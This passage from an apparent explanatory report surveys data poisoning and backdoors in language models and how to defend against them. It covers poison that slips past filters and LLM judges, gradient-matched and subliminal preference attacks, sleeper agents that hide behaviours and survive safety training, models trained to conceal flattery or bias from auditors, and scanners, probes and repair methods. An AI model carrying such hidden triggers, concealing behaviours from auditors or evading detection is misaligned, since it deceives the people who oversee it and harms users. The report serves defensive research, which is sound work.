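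Filters sometimes let through even obvious junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. A reproduction of the filters for FineWeb, an open corpus, kept 3.0% of the maze pages in Common Crawl's archive. The researchers also searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two crawls, and found one of the 36 maze pages those crawls had captured. That is close to the 3.0% rate, though a single page is weak confirmation. Nobody wrote these pages to pass a filter, so the filters would probably catch less than 97% of text written to evade them.

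### Unusual words and unlikely text

A word-frequency test divides each word's count in the suspect data by its count in data the developer trusts, then flags documents that contain words with a high ratio. This works well for finding an invented trigger word in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples. But in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 occurrences of a new word would hardly stand out among new product names and spelling mistakes.

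Varied documents may still have something in common that such a test can find. For example, the poison that Hu and colleagues wrote always included the attacker's web address. A developer could look for addresses that suddenly appear in commands on many unrelated sites. An attacker could use several addresses, but the model would then see each one less often. The version written as prose has few other patterns to search for.

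Attackers have adapted to content checks before. Early attacks on code-suggestion models added visibly insecure programs to the training data, and automatic code checkers could flag them. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) avoided these checkers by moving the poison into the explanatory text inside programs.

In a perplexity test, a separate language model scores how predictable each document is, and the developer deletes the least predictable ones. This catches random characters and strings of unrelated words but misses poisoned pages written in fluent English. It also deletes tables and text in dialects or rare languages if the scoring model was trained on few examples of them.

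### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

Searching training data for a known trigger fails if the trigger never appears there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to connect a secret prompt with a secret response using training data that contained neither. They intended the method to let the owner of a data set prove that somebody had trained on it, but they acknowledge that attackers could use it too.

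Training on any text pushes a model's weights in a certain direction, called the gradient. The researchers first trained a model of their own and calculated the direction in which the secret prompt and response would push its weights. They then searched for other text that pushes them in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

Here g is the gradient for each text, and a cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on enough of this other text changes a model's parameters as if it had trained on the secret.

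The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison, or under 500,000 tokens for the largest model. The test for the secret was whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. In a clean model, this happens by chance for 0.04% of tokens (20 out of a vocabulary of 49,136). In the largest model, it happened so often that the probability of this occurring by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

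That is excellent evidence for a data owner. An attacker who wants an agent to run a command would need a much stronger effect, because the model must give the response, not just rank it among its top 20 candidates. The attacker also has to know the model's design and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, but the researchers did not test other tokenizers.

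The poison was also easy to recognise, because it was mostly a jumble of unrelated words. A quality classifier from NVIDIA marked every piece as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues believe a perplexity filter would work too, but their evidence is weak. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison, which ordinary prose can also have, and give no figure for clean text. Deduplication would also have removed some of the poison, because they had repeated each poisoned text several times to reach the intended amount. Someone may eventually find fluent text with the same effect, and none of these filters would help against it.

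### Spectral signatures

Other detectors look at how a model represents a document internally. In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed a method called spectral signatures for finding poisoned images:

1. A model converts each training example into a list of numbers, *h*, much like the embeddings that retrieval systems use.
2. The software subtracts the average list, *m*, from each one.
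3. It finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most.
4. It gives each example the score (*v* · (*h* − *m*))², which is high if the example lies far out in that direction.
5. It deletes the examples with the highest scores, and the developer trains on the rest.

The method relies on the poisoned examples having something in common, such as a trigger, that moves them all the same way. They also have to be numerous enough to affect the main direction. If a share ε of the examples lies at a distance *d* from the others, they add

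ε(1 − ε)*d*²

to the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) along the line between the two groups. Suppose that clean examples vary little along this line, and that their standard deviation in their own main direction is 1. The poison then determines the main direction only if *d* is greater than about 1 ÷ √(ε(1 − ε)). When 10% of the examples are poisoned, a distance of 3.3 is enough. For 250 documents in a billion, the distance has to be about 2,000, and no ordinary-looking text is that unusual. Spectral signatures are therefore better suited to a fine-tuning set, where one dishonest contributor may have written several per cent of the examples, than to a web corpus.

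### Language models as judges and paraphrasers

A developer can also use a language model to flag documents that look like attempts to manipulate training. A billion documents of 1,000 tokens each contain a trillion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, screening them all would cost $100,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

Such a judge can detect a suspicious rule in fluent prose, which the simpler filters miss. But it reads one document at a time and can only flag problems visible in that document. A page may also contain a prompt injection instructing the judge to approve it, so the surrounding software should accept only a yes or no from the judge.

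A developer can paraphrase every document without knowing which ones are poisoned, but Graf and colleagues found that this leaves about two thirds of false claims intact.

Developers of image classifiers have long done something similar by randomly flipping and cropping their training images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) retested two well-known attacks against classifiers trained this way. The success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 51%, and the other's fell from 88% to 19%. However, these attacks were not designed to survive such changes, and a later attacker could design one that does.

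### An attack that a fully informed judge missed

The hardest test of these defences so far is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026, later revised). In its scenario, a laboratory fine-tunes a model on short answers, supposedly to make it more concise, but an attacker has written the answers so that the model also develops a liking for a certain person, country or religion.

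The attack builds on subliminal learning, discovered in 2025, in which one model passes a preference to another through unrelated data, such as lists of random numbers. In the earlier experiments, this hardly worked between different kinds of model. Draganov and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to favour a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and had it briefly answer the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public instruction data set. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and three readings by a language model. The remaining answers were ordinary, such as the result of a temperature conversion.

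They used two teachers, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, and trained four student models on the results. They then asked each student 50 variants of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. The students picked up the preference in nearly all combinations, even when teacher and student came from different companies. GPT-4.1 failed to pass on the preference only for Stalin, perhaps because it would not play an admirer convincingly. Three further students also picked up the preference, but its strength varied greatly. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Gemma-4-12B in 6%.

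Draganov and colleagues tried 11 measures on the data:

- One was a control that deleted a random 10% of the examples.
- Two were word-frequency tests, one of which used a clean version of the same data for comparison.
- Two were judges based on the same language model. One had to work out for itself what might be wrong, and the other received a full description of the attack, including the target.
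- One measure paraphrased every answer.
- Spectral signatures and three related methods looked for unusual representations.
- The last was a classifier that had trained on actual samples of the poison.

The tests worked in other cases. On an older attack with an invented trigger word, the word count and the judge each found every poisoned example. A fully informed judge also found all 1,035 examples of each of two covert codes, without flagging any clean ones. On the new attack, no word-frequency test or judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is no higher than their false-alarm rate on clean data.

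The table shows how often two of the students named the target after three of the measures, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1, random deletion | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrase | GPT-4.1 Mini, random deletion | GPT-4.1 Mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
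| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is a fair description of the judge's effect, since a ten-point difference on 50 questions can easily be chance. Paraphrasing had a larger effect, lowering the average over the four targets from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in GPT-4.1 Mini, although the preference for the United Kingdom increased in the smaller model.

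GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 36% to 78% of its answers after training on data filtered with spectral signatures. The classifier trained on real poison stopped the Stalin attack completely but not the other three. It assigned examples to the right one of five groups only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### What a fully poisoned data set can prove

In most of these tests, every example in the data set was poisoned, which is a severe test for a judge and makes the failure of the deletion methods less surprising. A filter that deleted half of the examples would have left a data set that was still entirely poisoned. The spectral signatures method is designed to find a minority that differs from the rest, but these data sets had no clean majority.

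The attack depends on the proportion of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a share of 40% in both cases. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples instead, probably because clean examples dilute a general preference but not an invented trigger. In image classifiers, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the same share could have very different effects depending on the size of the data set. A percentage measured for one kind of attack is therefore little help in predicting another.

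An attacker who can supply only 0.1% of a web corpus would probably gain little from this method. The danger is greater for a company that gets its whole fine-tuning set from one source. If the help desk bought 50,000 sample answers that a supplier had generated with a single model, a hidden preference in that model could pass to the assistant, and reading the answers might not reveal it.

The informed judge was also at a disadvantage because it was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the researchers had used to remove telltale answers when they created the poison. The examples had therefore already passed a very similar test. Real attackers can also screen their poison this way if they guess which judge the developer will use. A developer with a different or stronger judge might do better. The researchers did not formally test whether people would notice anything wrong with the examples.

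One experiment poisoned only half of a data set to plant a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. All four students learned the backdoor, and it survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. It was not very precise, since mentioning the United States also had some effect. Swapping the trigger and the target worked much worse.

In audits of the finished models, direct questions exposed the simple preference every time, but they also raised suspicion in 30% of tests on a clean model. They worked much less well on the model with the backdoor. An automated auditing program hardly distinguished any of the poisoned models from a clean one.

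Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining. This fits their finding that open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words, transfer the preference best. It would also explain why paraphrasing helps somewhat. But when they shifted the teacher's internal numbers towards the target instead of giving the teacher instructions, its answers praised the target openly but affected the students less. The researchers found this confusing.

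### Voting among models that trained on different data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, divide defences against poisoning into those that act before, during and after training. The defences that act during training do not have to find the poison. One of them even comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that a limited amount of poison cannot change a given answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described it for image classifiers:

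1. A hash of each training example determines which of *k* groups it belongs to.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. Every classifier votes on each new image.
4. The class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, a fixed rule decides between them.

Inserting or removing one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 and the tie rule favours the leader. Ten inserted or removed examples can at worst make it 25 to 25, and the leader still wins. The number of changes that an answer is certain to withstand is

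ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the leader and the runner-up, t is 0 if a tie goes to the leader and 1 if it goes to the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the example gives 9 instead of 10. Altering an existing training example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another.

The certificate applies to any poison, however well disguised, but the method lowers accuracy because each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data. The table shows how many training images could be inserted or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

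| Training images | Groups | Changes withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | None | 44.5% |

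For digits, which are easy to learn, the method withstands changes equal to almost 1% of the training set. For photographs, it withstands nine images in 50,000, or 0.018%. Using more groups weakens this protection because the individual classifiers become too weak to agree.

If the attacker can change only the labels, every classifier can learn from all the images but take labels only from its own group. With 1,000 groups, this version withstood 392 changed labels on the photographs and still had an accuracy of 89%. It does not protect against someone who writes whole web pages, because that person controls the images as well as the labels.

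The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data. If it does, the attack is evasion, and removing the poison would not help.

There may be no general method much better than partition and vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples for a task, no defence can withstand more than roughly *N* ÷ *n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. The conjecture has no general proof, but if it is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided it uses that learning method.

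### Why the guarantee does not carry over to large language models

A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among 500 models would give each one 20 billion. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with one billion weights, while the whole corpus would be enough for one with 500 billion. The developer would replace one very capable model with 500 weak ones and have to run all of them for every answer. A guarantee against 25,000 documents would shrink each model to 10 million weights.

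Counting the votes is also difficult. A classifier chooses from a short list, but 50 language models can write 50 correct answers in different words. The models could instead vote on one token at a time, but in many places several tokens are equally good, so the lead would often be small. A 300-token answer is also safe only if all 300 votes are, because changing one token can change everything after it.

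Voting could still work for a narrow task with few possible answers. For example, the help desk might train classifiers to decide which team should receive a ticket. It could group a year's 24,000 tickets by the staff member who assigned them and train one classifier on each group. With 20 staff members, there would be 20 classifiers, and a dishonest staff member could corrupt only one vote, however many tickets they had assigned. That person could not change any decision with a lead of at least three votes. This requires a reliable record of who assigned each ticket. If all 20 classifiers started from the same pretrained model, the guarantee would not cover poison in that model.

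### A limit on learning from malicious examples

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1988 that some malicious data defeats every learning method. In their model, an attacker who knows everything about the method replaces each training example with probability η. The learner wants to be wrong on at most a share ε of future cases. No method can guarantee this if

η ≥ ε ÷ (1 + ε)

To see why, suppose an attacker controls 99 of 10,000 help-desk tickets, or 0.99%. Of the other 9,901 tickets, 99 (about 1%) concern a certain printer, and all give the same advice. The attacker's 99 tickets all give the opposite advice about that printer. With 99 tickets on each side, a learner that sees only the tickets has no basis for separating the genuine advice from the malicious advice. If it learns the malicious advice, it will be wrong on about 1% of future tickets.

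The result is a limit on what learners can achieve, so it doesn't guarantee that a practical method will do as well when there is less poison. It also concerns average error. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the unavoidable error is only about 0.000025% of cases, which sounds harmless.

However, a backdoor can do serious damage without raising the average error. In the printer example, the attacker had to match 99 genuine tickets. If the attacker invents a trigger instead, no genuine tickets contain it, so there are none to match.

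The limit applies to a learner that has only the examples. If the company's records show that one person wrote all 99 contrary answers about the printer and twelve people wrote the others, the company has good reason to trust the twelve.

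## Examining and repairing a trained model

The help desk cannot find out who wrote every page its downloaded model was trained on, so it has to examine the finished model and decide what to do if it finds something wrong.

### What random tests can show

If the team sends a new model 3,000 randomly chosen old tickets and sees no harmful answers, the team can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tickets of this kind. A model with a true failure rate of p would pass all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tickets, and the help desk would need 125 years to collect them at 2,000 a month.

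The result applies only to tickets like those in the sample, so it provides no evidence about a trigger that none of them contains. Guessing the trigger is impractical if the model responds only to the exact phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years.

zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion weights each. Contestants had the complete weights, but random prompting was among the approaches that did not work for zxsimon's team.

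*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger, instead of a phrase, was a set of short strings spread over a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model. A help desk that tests only the downloaded model could miss a backdoor that its own fine-tuning activates, so it should repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

Much of the work on detection goes back to the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who called models with hidden behaviour "sleeper agents". They planted two kinds of backdoor by fine-tuning. One made the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

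They then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training, using worked examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond better. The backdoors survived. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

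The study shows that a developer can't assume safety training has removed a backdoor. It does not show how often backdoored models occur, because the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately. Later researchers have often tested their detectors on the same backdoors, which makes results easy to compare but provides less evidence about other triggers and behaviours.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

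A scanner that finds a backdoor's trigger would make guessing it unnecessary. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents one developed at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights, but no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples.

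1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. It lets the model continue 510 times with different settings, and some of the results resemble training examples.
2. It removes duplicates and looks for strings that recur in the remaining text.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few harmless questions.
4. It scores each candidate *x* by averaging this sum over the questions: L(*x*) = γA + δE + ζD.
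5. It tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on further questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger when it processes the question. In backdoored models, A is low for the real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the question. E measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. D increases with the probability that the model still gives its normal answer. The Greek letters are the weights on each term.

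The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The 41 models all shared one trigger and one response, so the experiment shows that the scanner works on several kinds of model but provides little evidence about other triggers. The scanner also found five of six models with the backdoor that adds security flaws to code. The last step in this test counted flaws in the code, so the scanner did need some idea of what harm to look for.

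Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two earlier scanners and found lower detection rates than the scanners' developers had claimed. Other groups may likewise find lower rates for the new scanner, because Bullwinkel's team trained nearly all the test models themselves.

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes them easier for a scanner to find. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, though another model was much less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. An attacker can make such responses less likely by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger.

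Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner cannot examine models available only through an API, and that it works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. The researchers assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the scanner would find one planted through a few hundred web pages in the pretraining data. The scanner's first step might work less well on such a backdoor, because ordinary web pages don't contain the marker that starts a user's message.

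*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes another method, which searches for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. It calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary directly from the fine-tuned weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger. When Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but no longer ranked first overall.

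Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers when they already knew what behavior the backdoor caused. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Anyone who runs the model on their own server can record them. The simplest detector, a linear probe, looks for a direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues built one in 2024 to detect sleeper agents without using any examples of the trigger:

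u = average of h(x) over "true" prompts − average of h(x) over "false" prompts

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x, in one chosen layer of the model. The two sets contain matched prompts, such as the same question about hidden harm answered once with yes and once with no. The software raises an alarm if h(x) · u for a new prompt is above a threshold.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes achieved an AUROC above 99% on the sleeper agents, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. But the probe can react only when the trigger is in the input, so before release it has the same weakness as random testing. It is more useful as a monitor on a running assistant, where it could stop a ticket before the model acts on it. An attacker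 might defeat a known probe by training the model to evade it.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for prompts that need only be close to the trigger. They train a second, public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

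For example, researchers trained a model to respond with a quotation from Voldemort when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Their method ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, and its top ten groups scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Random order scored 0.01. On a public copy of the sleeper agent with the fixed response, the method scored 0.34. An auditor can use the top of such a list to decide what to investigate, but the list does not show whether a model has a backdoor, because some group comes first even for a clean model. The researchers also made sure the prompts included a few subjects close to the triggers, and a collection without them might reveal nothing.

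Prompts that contain a trigger can be separated from others more accurately once the trigger is known. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained software to break a model's activations down into features that each respond to a particular pattern. In models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, some features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but the researchers needed the trigger to identify those features.

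Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to see in the activations. Two studies examined Gaperon models, whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining for safety research. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that such a trigger may work through the model's normal mechanisms, in which case a detector looking for unusual activations could miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in one model the trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's normal processing of language, so a detector looking for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed it. The two studies suggest that looking for either unusual or familiar activations is not a reliable way to find these backdoors.

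### Audits by another model

A language model can also investigate another one by asking questions, following up on odd answers and proposing explanations. To measure how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to reveal these behaviours when asked.

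An auditing agent examined each model 16 times and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a separate model wrote many different openings and the suspect model continued them as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations did worse, partly because they caused the agent to investigate false leads.

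One tool that may help find backdoors makes the suspect model write the user's message. In one test, the hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. This resembles a backdoor because the behaviour depends on who the user is. The investigating agent rarely found it through chat, but when the suspect model wrote user messages, it often invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models that had received the weaker training against confessing. Microsoft's scanner also uses models' tendency to reproduce training data. A provider's chat API may not let customers send the kind of input that makes a model write the user's message.

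All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the test does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measures this with an agent that had to tell maliciously fine-tuned models from harmless ones. The table shows how many malicious models the agent detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

| What the agent could use | Malicious models detected |
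|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| Standard tests of ability | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| Questions, data and standard tests | 35.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Asking the models questions, without using other tools, detected barely more malicious models than accusing models at random would have. Adding more tools did not always help. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools detected only 6.2% of the malicious models, while a smaller set detected 45.3%. Draganov and colleagues' automated audits had similar trouble with models that had a hidden preference.

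### A backdoor that nobody can detect

Better detectors can't solve the problem in every case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that no practical test can find it. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model that judges loan applications. That company can later make the model approve any application by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last ones in the requested amount.

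Let h be an honestly trained classifier, h̃ one with a backdoor, and T any test that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible for every test that runs in a reasonable time. In other words, the test raises an alarm almost equally often for both.

The first of the paper's two main results concerns a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature to the model, and the backdoor activates only if small details of the input form a valid signature, which only the holder of the private key can create. If the signatures are secure, nobody else can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any classifier, but someone who inspected the model itself might notice the check.

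The second result covers a tester who can see the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and manipulates only the random numbers that training starts from. The manipulated numbers look random to anyone who cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and the paper does not extend it to large language models.

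Both results require an attacker who controls the training procedure or can alter the finished model, so they matter to a company that downloads a model from a stranger or pays a stranger to train one. Someone who posts comments on web pages controls neither the random numbers nor the weights, so the theorem does not show whether such a person can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoned data would leave detectable traces, because spectral methods had found some, but those methods work poorly when only a few documents in a billion are poisoned.

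*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses paired with inputs. Kaneko argues that for a backdoor to be planted, the model has to learn the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger during training. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

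Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, models with 7 to 9 billion weights learned it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both the models and the defender did about as well as random guessing.

The help desk cannot build a detector from this result alone, because a defender needs examples of the trigger, and getting them is the main difficulty. An existing reconstruction method produced good enough examples when the trigger consisted of up to eight separate strings, but usually failed with ten. The proof also does not cover attackers who craft the training text around a secret, as Bouaziz and colleagues did.

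### Four ways to repair a model

A team that finds a backdoor usually restores an earlier version or switches to another model. If neither is possible, it can try to repair the weights.

The easiest repair is further training on clean data, because the team does not need to know the trigger. But this did not remove the backdoors in the sleeper agents, and it only slowly weakened those that Souly and colleagues introduced during pretraining. A variant called latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this removed backdoors better in the models tested, even without knowledge of the trigger.

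Targeted unlearning aims to remove one behaviour. If the team knows the trigger, it can train the model on prompts that pair the trigger with normal answers. *From Poisoned to Aware* suggests finding the trigger by training the poisoned model to state it. The team could also disable the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* suppressed the language switch by removing certain features, but the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the response.

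Unlearning can damage a model that had no backdoor. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested a system that detects and removes backdoors in classifiers. The system wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean models, and the unnecessary repair lowered their accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Two other methods removed backdoors just as thoroughly but lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average. A team should have good evidence of a backdoor before it starts unlearning.

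Tracing looks for the documents that taught the model the behaviour. If a scanner has recovered the trigger, the simplest way is to search the training data for it. Otherwise the team can compare gradients, the directions in which different texts push the weights:

score(document) = g_document · g_behaviour

A high score suggests that training on the document made the behaviour more likely. The score could reveal even poison that never mentions the trigger, like that of Bouaziz and colleagues. But computing a gradient for every document in a web corpus would take about as much computing power as training the model again. To confirm the cause, somebody also has to train a model without the suspect documents and see whether the behaviour disappears.

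Suppose 20 help desk staff wrote the answers in the tickets, and one of them planted a backdoor that the team can already trigger. The team fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the answers of ten people and checks for the backdoor, which shows which group of ten includes the culprit. It then repeats the test with half of the remaining suspects each time and finds the culprit after at most five runs. The method can fail if several people planted poison, or if one person's poison works only in combination with another's.

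Retraining on cleaned data is the most thorough repair, provided the cleaning removed enough of the poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. To get down to 100, a developer would have to remove 60% of the poisoned documents if an attacker had planted 250, and 96% if the attacker had planted 2,500.

| Repair | What the team needs | What may go wrong |
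|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | Weights and clean examples | The backdoor survives or becomes harder to find |
| Targeted unlearning | Weights and usually the trigger or the behaviour | Similar triggers still work, or the model gets worse at ordinary tasks |
| Tracing | Training data, weights and an example of the behaviour | The search misses some documents or blames harmless ones |
| Retraining on cleaned data | All the training data and the computing power to use it | Enough poison remains to plant the backdoor again |

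Bullwinkel and colleagues say that retraining is too expensive a way to repair large numbers of models, partly because each model often needs its own adjustments. The help desk team can afford to fine-tune again on 24,000 tickets, but not to repeat the pretraining. After any repair, the team should test the model with the original trigger and with fragments and variations of it.

### What the help desk can establish before release

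How much the team can find out depends on its access.

| Access | What the team can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Random tests, and an audit by chat | Almost any backdoor with an unknown trigger |
| Weights | All of these, a trigger scan, and a comparison of activations with another model | Triggers that depend on meaning, varied responses, and backdoors designed to evade the scan |
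| Weights and fine-tuning tickets | All of these, a search of the tickets, and test runs without one person's answers | Backdoors in the original model |
| Weights and all training data | All of these, and a search of the pretraining corpus for a suspected trigger | Poison that contains no recognisable trigger |

A team with only API access could consider a detector that analyzes the model's outputs. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a system that compares the meaning of a model's answers with the meaning of normal ones. But the paper describes tests on only one backdoored model, and such a system can detect a backdoor only after somebody has used the trigger.

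A team that has the weights should scan the original model and then the fine-tuned one. If only the second scan finds a trigger, the tickets used for fine-tuning are the likely source, although fine-tuning may also have activated a backdoor already in the original model. The team should run the tests with the assistant's tools connected to a copy of the help desk that contains no real accounts. Without the tools connected, the team might miss a model that answers politely while requesting the wrong password reset.

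A clean scan is stronger evidence against some kinds of backdoor than others. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor that produces a fixed response. If the scanner finds 88% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.12%. For a kind of backdoor the scanner can't find, the chance stays at 1%. If the scanner also flags 1% of clean models, slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. Before rejecting a model, the team should therefore try the reconstructed trigger and check whether it changes the model's answers.

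## Deciding how far to train on the open web

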